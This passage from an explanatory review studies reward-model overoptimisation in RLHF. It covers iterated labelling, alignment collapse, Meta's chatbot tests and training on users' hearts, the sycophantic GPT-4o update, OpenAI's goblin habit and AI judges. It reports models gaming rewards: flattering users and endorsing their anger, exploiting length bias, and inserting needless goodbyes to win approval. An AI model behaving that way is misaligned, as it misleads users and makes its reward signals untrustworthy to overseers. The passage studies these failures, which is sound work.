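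The largest policy overoptimised less than the smallest. IPO, a related method, also overoptimised less than DPO, and showed little or no decline at the largest size. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. A length penalty did not solve the problem. The accuracy of DPO's implied reward on the labelled pairs predicted the policy's quality poorly.

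DPO can fail in this way because its loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in its training data. Suppose training halves the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Their ratio stays the same, so the loss doesn't change, but the lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be worse than either. Ordinary RLHF would at least sample and score those answers, even if it scored some wrongly.

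Later comparisons of PPO and DPO don't show a consistent winner. In the summarisation tests by Ackermann and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by 62.9% to 43.7% with a 1-billion-parameter policy, but DPO won by 64.8% to 47.3% with a related 2.8-billion-parameter policy, in a single run. DPO did better with few preference comparisons, and PPO did better with more. Longer training made DPO worse, so Ackermann and colleagues reported its results after 100,000 training examples, while PPO ran for 300,000. Repeating the same preference comparisons in DPO adds no evidence about the answers its policy has started to write.

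## Does collecting fresh labels as the model changes solve the problem?

Fresh labels are the most direct remedy for distribution shift, because they cover the answers the policy writes now. In iterated RLHF, a developer trains a policy, has people compare its answers, adds these comparisons to the old ones, trains a new reward model, and trains the policy again. This considerably reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it, and later rounds help less.

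The three-answer example shows why a second round of labels can help so much. With β at 0.5, training raises the fabricated answer from 0.1% to 88% of what the policy writes. The share of random answer pairs that compare the fabricated answer with a different one rises from about one in 500 to one in five, so a thousand new labels would include about 200 such comparisons instead of two. If the reward model learned the right score from them, the next policy would no longer favour the fabricated answer, but the developer would have had to train a bad policy to find the fault.

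### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated Anthropic's reward models and policies roughly once a week. Their reward models had been less reliable on high-scoring answers, and they suspected that the data contained too few of them. A policy trained to score highly writes many such answers, so they gave the newest policies to crowdworkers and added their comparisons to the dataset. They then trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing with the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which would leave crowdworkers with little to compare, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

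They also ran a controlled test with two policies of 52 billion parameters, training each policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons. The first set consisted mostly of comparisons between answers from the initial models. The second took a third of its comparisons from that original set, a third from answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and a third from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, and because the two sets were the same size, the gain didn't come from having more labels. The test leaves out some of the labour, though, because people had to label data in earlier rounds to produce the later policies.

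Collecting fresh labels also requires asking crowdworkers the right question. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what an excellent response would be. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers pick the best response in future.

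Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the team trained five successive versions using 1.4 million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. It explains that a reward model's accuracy can quickly drop on answers from an improved policy, so the team collected new comparisons using the latest versions before each round of training. Meta thought fresh labels were worth buying, but the report has no controlled comparison of fresh and old labels, so it doesn't show how much the fresh ones helped.

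The Llama 2 team also learned to keep older training data. They trained the third version of the policy only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. They fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the policy's training data.

### What could k rounds achieve in theory?

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to several rounds. In one round, a policy at distance d from its starting point gains d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k gains gives

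gold reward after k rounds = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is k times the one-round curve at distance d/k. Each round still peaks at the same distance, so k rounds can go k times as far and gain k times as much. The table uses the illustrative values from the earlier curves, α = 0.5 and β = 0.18.

| Rounds | Gain at a total of 35 nats | Highest possible gain | KL divergence at that peak (nats) |
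|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 140 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 560 |

The extra gain, βd log k, comes entirely from reducing the loss from the β term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data. The α term doesn't change, so iteration doesn't help with random noise in the scores.

The prediction rests on two assumptions. One is that α and β stay the same in every round, so the fourth reward model scores its policy's answers as accurately as the first did. The other is that distances add up, so two rounds that each move the policy by 3 leave it at a distance of 6.

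Even if both assumptions hold, the formula must fail for very large k, because it predicts that dividing training into more rounds can improve the policy without limit over a fixed distance. This prediction arises because the one-round curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues say their formula probably doesn't hold. They expected it to break down below some minimum distance per round and left finding that distance to later research.

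### What happened over four simulated rounds?

Wolf and colleagues tested iteration on AlpacaFarm's instructions, using a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter simulated labeller. In each of four rounds, the labeller compared two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. They used a very weak KL penalty, so the policies drifted far enough for overoptimisation to appear.

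In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats, so the answers were worse than at the start of training. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergences, if each round's policy restarted from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also hid part of the problem, because the two reward models' score distributions still differed at high KL divergences.

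Pooling all the comparisons so far gave the best results, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives used only 1,000, taken either from the latest round or from a mixture of all rounds. Training on either of these smaller sets still worked much better than training on the first round's 1,000 comparisons, so fresh labels helped even when the number of labels stayed the same. Pooling added the benefit of more data, which may be unusually large here because, in the simulation by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

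The policy's starting point mattered at least as much:

| Where each round's policy starts | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The supervised model | Most robust, with steady improvement |
| A point between the last round's start and its final policy | Steady improvement on average, but lower gold reward |
| The last round's final policy | Overoptimised again in round two, with a mean gold reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

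A policy that has already overoptimised is hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Its answers have become so alike that it rarely samples a good alternative for training to reinforce. Restarting training avoids this problem but discards any useful progress the last policy had made.

These results contradict the assumption of constant coefficients. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, but when the policy did that, the distance accumulated and the gains disappeared. Restarting from the supervised model meant that each round repeated the same distance, so the distances didn't add up either. Iteration then improved the one-round curve instead of adding a new curve to the end of the last one.

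The simulation is an imperfect test of the formula because each round ran well past its peak. A developer who stopped every round early might safely continue from the last policy, and Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping is important for any method that doesn't restart. Their models were also tiny by current standards. Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million, so the levelling-off after three rounds may not occur in larger systems.

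Faults can also take several rounds to correct. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), where GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, training kept amplifying a bias in the second and third rounds. The amplification largely stopped only in the fifth round, when the answers also improved less.

### When the policy produces the reward model's data

In iterated RLHF, the reward model determines which answers the policy learns to write, and those answers become the next reward model's training data. Ideally, this loop would settle at a stable reward model, one that doesn't change when the developer retrains it on answers from the policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees this under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

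Reinforcement learning often violates that condition. In the three-answer example with β at 0.5, lowering the fabricated answer's score from 5 to 4 cuts its probability from 88% to 51%, and lowering the score to 3 cuts it to 12%. So a modest correction can shift the policy to quite different answers, some of which may have their own errors.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what ordinary training leaves out of this loop. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J the policy's usual objective. Let φ\* be the parameters that the reward model reaches when retrained on the policy's answers. Since φ\* depends on θ, the chain rule gives

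full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the one that PPO and similar algorithms follow, and it treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which the paper calls the steering term, accounts for the way a change in the policy's answers changes the next reward model. To find dφ\*/dθ, note that retraining stops where the reward model's loss L has a slope of zero. If θ changes slightly, φ\* has to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero, so

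dφ\*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

Gauthier and colleagues describe an "alignment collapse" that can happen when training ignores the steering term. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. This cycle can continue indefinitely without the policy reaching the answers people want.

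They also say that retraining reinforces the errors. Correct labels on an overrated answer should lower its score, so this isn't the obvious result. But retraining would reinforce the errors if the labellers shared the reward model's mistake, for example because they couldn't tell that the sources in the three-answer example were invented.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the steering term to the reward. For a reward model trained to predict quality directly, the correction to each answer's score is proportional to

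−(score − true quality) × (size of the score's gradient)²

The squared gradient measures how strongly one label on the answer would change its score. Suppose the reward model gives one point for every 100 words. A 200-word answer and a padded 500-word answer both have a true quality of 2. The short answer scores 2 and needs no correction. The padded one scores 5, an error of 3, and its gradient is 5, so the correction is −3 × 25 = −75. With a weight of 0.05, its adjusted score is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25, so training now favours the short answer.

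The approximation saves computing time, and it has another advantage over the full steering term. The full term favours any answer that would make the next reward model give the policy higher scores, which could include answers that mislead the reward model. The approximation includes only the effect that labelling an answer would have on that answer's own score, so it reliably counts against overrated answers.

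True quality is unknown in practice, so the researchers also tested a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from the reward model's last two updates. If the reward model's preference for one answer over another has just weakened, it was probably too confident in that preference. The estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time in their language-model experiment.

In that experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score or adjusted score. The researchers then tested the policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used another language model to judge the answers.

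| Comparison with ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the simulated labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the lookahead version could be used with real people, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double it to about 0.057. The researchers did only one training run of each kind, limited answers to 32 tokens during training, and updated only the reward model's final layer. Their derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. In a smaller experiment, this was false at all 81 points they checked.

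Another weakness is that the simulated labeller was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and rated answers by the probability it assigned to their wording. Correcting scores towards its ratings may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The comparisons also don't show whether ordinary training made the original model's answers worse, so they are weak evidence that alignment collapse happens in language models.

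The evidence for collapse is clearer in the paper's small simulations, which also suggest simpler remedies. When a reward model with two 32-unit layers was trained on only the 50 most recent examples, the policy approached the best answer and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units or keeping every past example largely prevented this, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. Like the pooling results of Wolf and colleagues, these findings favour keeping old comparisons while adding new ones, as Anthropic and Meta were already doing.

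### Later labels are harder to make

As a policy improves, the differences between its answers become smaller. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on comparisons from each stage of data collection. It was right on 74% of the pairs from the initial models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from the iterated policies, even though its training data included all three kinds.

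Meta's labellers had the same difficulty. They rated how much better their preferred answer was, and *Llama 2* reports that the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" ratings rose dramatically over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of these near-ties.

Small differences between answers take many more votes to settle. If each labeller independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, about nine votes are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At 60%, it takes about 65 votes, and at 55% about 270. A developer doesn't have to settle every close pair, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. But for the policy to keep improving, the reward model needs some way to learn these small differences.

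The amount of labelling also grew. Meta's first batch had 5,561 comparisons and its last had 249,356, while the average example lengthened from 547 tokens to 1,008. Some of this growth was deliberate, since the team hired more annotators and asked for longer conversations.

### How often should the labels be updated?

Collecting labels in smaller batches keeps them closer to the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues compared labelling throughout training with labelling only the original model's answers. With 60,000 labels for each method, people preferred the summaries from continuous labelling on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On the simpler style tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

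Continuous labelling was hard to run, however. Label collection, reward-model training and policy training all had to work at once, so a bug in any of them could ruin the run. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices. They said that because quality control was difficult, they failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

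Collecting labels in frequent batches takes much more compute if the developer retrains everything each time. Asghari and colleagues tested a periodic method that collects 25,600 labels at a time and, after each batch, trains a new reward model and policy from scratch on all the data so far. With k equal batches, this processes (k + 1)/2 times as much data as training once at the end. Collecting 200,000 labels this way takes about eight rounds and processes 4.5 times as much data. Retraining after every 64 labels would process more than 1,500 times as much.

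Their online method avoids this by making a small update to the existing reward model and policy after every 64 labels. Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable, though. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and stopping early or learning more slowly gave worse results than their final method.

The solution was to add a small positive number to the training signal for both answers. The signal is the predicted chance that one answer beats the other, minus one half. If the reward model gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, its signal is 0.2 and the other answer's is −0.2. Adding 0.05, for example, changes these to 0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the better answer more than it discourages the worse one. This may help because probability taken from a rejected answer can go to answers that nobody has judged, a problem DPO also has.

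The simulated labeller in these experiments replied immediately, but human labellers would delay every update. The online method needed about 20,000 labels, or about 313 batches of 64. If 64 people worked in parallel and each comparison took three minutes, labelling would add about 16 hours to the run. If each comparison took 80 minutes, as with the long reports discussed earlier, it would add more than 17 days, even with people labelling around the clock. One slow labeller in any batch would delay the whole run.

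## What has happened in deployed systems?

Few companies that release chatbots publish both their reward models' scores and data on how users behaved. The fullest public record comes from Meta, where Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the character chatbots discussed earlier. They relied mainly on annotators' comparisons before the public launch in July 2024. After the launch, they tested each of eight new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days.

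The tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which users engaged with the chatbots, and depth is the average activity among users who were active at all. The win rates in the table show how often the reward model scored a new version's reply above the previous version's. "Internal" conversations are those that staff and contractors had with the models.

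| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
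| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

### Why did version 12 fail?

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations but the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable, and had overfitted it to the kind of user conversations in the reward model's training data. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%.

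A simple calculation supports their suspicion of high win rates. Suppose annotators prefer the new version's reply on a share w of prompts, and the reward model agrees with them on a share a of prompts, whichever version they prefer. Then

reward model's win rate = a · w + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

If the reward model's accuracy a were 0.725, about what Meta's reward models reached on familiar data, a win rate of 70.7% would mean that annotators preferred version 12 on 96% of prompts. That is hard to believe, because before launch they had preferred each new version to the last in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so a rate this high probably came from errors that favoured the new version. Smaller errors of this kind were already present before launch, when the reward model's win rates for the same comparisons ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%.

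But an inflated score doesn't always mean a worse model. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65%, and both did very well with users, so a strict limit would have blocked two of the best releases. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. One failure isn't enough to test either rule, especially since the fall in depth barely exceeded its margin of error.

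The failure may have had other causes. Nie and colleagues cite it as one reason they don't use predictions of users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. If version 12 was trained on such predictions, a poorly chosen reward signal could have caused part of the failure. The excess of emojis mentioned earlier doesn't appear in their detailed figures, where 16.7% of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

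In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier conversation turns in the training prompts. Correcting the reward model would not remove that influence, so they now clean the prompts too.

### How well did reward models score later conversations?

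The team retrained its reward model on each new batch of comparisons, and the table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators. The first figure in each cell is for static data, where annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation, and the second is for interactive data, where they chatted with the character themselves.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
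|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

On October's data, the September reward model agreed with annotators on 57.2% of the static pairs and 50.3% of the interactive ones, the latter no better than chance. The next reward model, trained on October's data, reached 72.1% and 64.4%. The same pattern occurred in November and December.

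After training, accuracy on the new pairs rose by 12 to 17 points for both static and interactive data. This suggests that distribution shift, rather than harder comparisons, caused the low accuracy before training, since accuracy would have stayed low if the pairs had simply been too close to call. Difficulty, which Nie and colleagues mention as a possible factor in the interactive data, is a better explanation for why interactive accuracy remained 7 to 12 points below static accuracy even on familiar batches.

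The table gives less support to the idea that the policy drifted steadily away from old labels, because the September reward model scored about the same on December's static pairs as on October's. With steady drift, it should have done worse on December's. Each batch seems to have differed from the others in its own way. The policy had changed between batches, but so had the users' conversations and the product, which gained image generation that autumn. The replies also came from several sources, including prompts that told a model to rewrite a reply. A reward model might gain accuracy on a batch partly by learning to recognise that month's style of rewriting.

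Whatever the mixture of causes, a developer in this position can't rely on last month's reward model to choose between this month's replies.

### Do recent conversations make better training prompts?

Meta also tested how the age of prompts affects reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier models' conversations. In a test on users, the version trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

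Each prompt here is a fixed conversation history, and the policy writes only the next reply. An older prompt therefore contains replies from an older model, and the current policy might never have reached that point in the conversation. The result is good evidence that this kind of shift matters in a real product. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's own earlier replies, because recent conversations also reflect what users currently want to discuss.

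All these results measure success by engagement, which a chatbot could raise by flattering people or making them dependent on it. Version 12 failed by that measure. The other versions succeeded by it, but that doesn't show they were good for users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that less time spent in a product is often a sign that it worked, although the company also tracks how often people come back.

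### Training on users' reactions

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on a released product also comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the weight on one reward, which came from a model that predicted whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

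| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the first increase is roughly 100 extra hearts per million replies, and its true size could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The larger increase is much more certain. The helpfulness scores come from a second reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so they are indirect evidence that the answers became less useful.

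The goodbyes are easier to interpret because people often gave a heart as they ended a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training then made the policy say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. These changes occurred despite a KL penalty and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

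The reward model had looked excellent before training. Across ten earlier assistants, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. Higher scores still brought more hearts after training, so the main problem was a badly chosen signal. Distribution shift also contributed, because the link between goodbyes and satisfaction had held in conversations that users were ending, and the trained policy said goodbye in other kinds of conversation.

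Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the smaller weight. They also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, but had not tested this. Nie and colleagues found similar faults in models that predict a thumbs-up. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one at the end of a conversation, so these models favoured long answers and pleasantries.

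### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

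A small change in weights can have a large effect when two rewards pull in opposite directions. Suppose the primary reward gives a correcting answer one point more than an agreeing one, while the reward based on users' ratings gives the agreeing answer two points more. These numbers are invented. If users' ratings have weight v and the primary reward has weight 1 − v, then

advantage of correcting = (1 − v) · 1 − v · 2 = 1 − 3v

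Suppose also that the reference policy is equally likely to agree or correct, and that β is 0.1. The best policy then agrees 27% of the time at a weight of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. Several minor changes could also shift the policy from mostly correcting to mostly agreeing.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update. Two days later, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

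A reward model that predicted users' ratings more accurately would probably not have prevented this. Users in the trial liked the update, so the new reward may have been predicting their reactions correctly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is a fault in how signals were chosen and weighted. Distribution shift may also have contributed, for example if the primary reward model had been trained on few answers as flattering as those the policy began to write. But OpenAI published no reward curves or accuracy figures that could show this.

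Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to add sycophancy tests. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also changed its training, grading answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grades as a reward. The average sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but if the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, they may partly reflect answers that suit the grader.

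### A reward for one personality changes the others

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It took OpenAI several model releases to explain the change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

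Responses written with the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. During training, creature words increased by almost the same proportion in answers written with and without these instructions, even though the reward applied only to answers written with them. This fits the earlier point that rewarding some answers also makes similar ones more likely, including answers to prompts the reward never covered.

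The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI reused models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins or gremlins. A KL penalty does little against a habit that the reference policy already has, because it only penalizes departures from that policy. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

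The goblins were mostly harmless, and they were so conspicuous that they were much easier to trace than a slight tendency towards overconfidence would have been. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, so the case is better evidence about learned habits and imperfect rewards in general than about human labels.

### How do other developers limit the damage?

Some technical reports describe precautions that developers took against the problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run they document, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The simulations showed the same pattern, but this model has over 600 billion parameters. Its helpfulness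 reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, so errors in human labelling can't be the direct cause.

The short final stage had the intended effect. It raised the released model's score on ArenaHard, a chat test with an AI judge, from 75.6 to 92.3, and also raised its Codeforces rating. But this stage also trained the model on code and mathematics with automatic checks, so the gains can't be attributed to the preference reward alone. The judgements behind the reward model also used ArenaHard's prompt format, which probably made that test unusually favourable to the model.

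*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its developers checked their reward models for a bias towards long answers and tried to correct it before training, but the policy often exploited the bias anyway. They now monitor answer length during reinforcement learning and recalibrate the reward model as soon as they see it growing.

More recent practice combines several of these precautions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used no new human labels and trained against a public reward model from the Skywork project. It added a length penalty because earlier training stages had made answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful. It also measured the reward on a separate set of prompts every five steps, and the released model came from the 29th iteration. Such a check can reveal that gains don't carry over to new prompts, but not that the reward model overrates answers with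 the same flaw on both sets of prompts.

### How much can companies' own reports prove?

These reports establish that large, released models exploit faulty rewards even when developers use KL penalties and monitor training. The randomised tests at Meta show that the trained models caused the changes in users' behaviour. But most of those tests compared whole releases, which could include changes other than training. For instance, version 9 of the character chatbot introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%.

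Nobody can tell from such reports how often overoptimisation happens. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update and the goblins after users had noticed them, and a company has less reason to describe a flaw that nobody outside it has seen. Developers also discard many training runs before release and rarely say why.

Most of these accounts lack the measurement needed to tell distribution shift from a badly chosen signal. A company could collect new labels on a withdrawn model's answers, using the same instructions as before, and check its old reward model against them. If the reward model's accuracy had fallen sharply, distribution shift would be the likely cause. If the reward model still agreed with the labellers, and both preferred the answers that made the company withdraw the model, the problem would be what the company had asked people to judge.

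## Can AI judges or automatic checks replace human labels?

Developers can avoid most human labelling by using another language model as a judge, or an automatic check such as an answer key or test suite. Both can score every answer the policy writes during training, which people are far too slow to do. A judge has learned from data what good answers look like, so it may misjudge the policy's answers when distribution shift makes them unlike that data. An automatic check applies the same rule however much the policy changes, but the rule may leave out things the developer cares about.

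### Labels from written principles

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model applies them. The researchers gave a model a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" then served as the label. If these are 80% and 20%, the reward model's loss is

loss = −0.8 · log P(A preferred to B) − 0.2 · log P(B preferred to A)

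An AI judge can label a comparison with a probability instead of a single choice. If it gives one answer an 80% chance of being better, the reward model's training loss is smallest when the two scores differ by log 4, or about 1.4, so the label also records how strong the preference is. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI labels of this kind for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that people liked summaries from policies trained on AI labels about as much as those from policies trained on human labels. They also had a model score the policy's answers directly, without a separate reward model.

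A separate reward model trained on AI labels goes out of date as the policy changes, just as one trained on human labels does, but relabelling with AI costs little. If the judge scores the policy's current answers directly, there is no fixed set of comparisons for the policy to drift away from, though the judge still makes errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias.

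AI judges need far less time than human labellers. In the calibrated-judge study by Agnihotri and Kapoor, a judge with 26 billion parameters scored 256 mathematics answers in 146 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, a million answers would take about 160 hours, compared with 25,000 hours of human work for the million short answers in the earlier example. Assuming the processor costs $2 an hour, the judge would cost about $320, compared with at least $375,000 for the human labels.

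Some AI judges also agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', while those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43. Both the experts and the AI judges found soundness the hardest quality to agree on.

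Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In a small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge's safety-risk labels matched the author's in 72.2% of cases. Giving every case the most common label would have matched 79.6%, and the judge matched none of the author's 11 labels that marked a case as risky.

### Judges that reason, and rubrics

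Newer judges often write out an analysis before giving a score, which lets them check a calculation or compare an answer with each part of the request. Writing the analysis takes more computing. Scoring took up 43% of each training step for Agnihotri and Kapoor, even though their judge wrote nothing before giving its score. They estimate that a judge writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer would have to generate 10 to 100 times as much. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments showed that a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a better policy.

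Developers can make a judge's task easier by giving it one of the expert-written rubrics described earlier, which splits "Is this a good answer?" into narrower questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

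Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for advising urgent care if the pain was sudden, 3 for naming both a stiff neck and confusion as warning signs, and 4 for not recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but mentions only a stiff neck earns 9/12, or 0.75. If the judge counts the second criterion as met anyway, the reward rises to 1, and training no longer rewards the policy for mentioning confusion.

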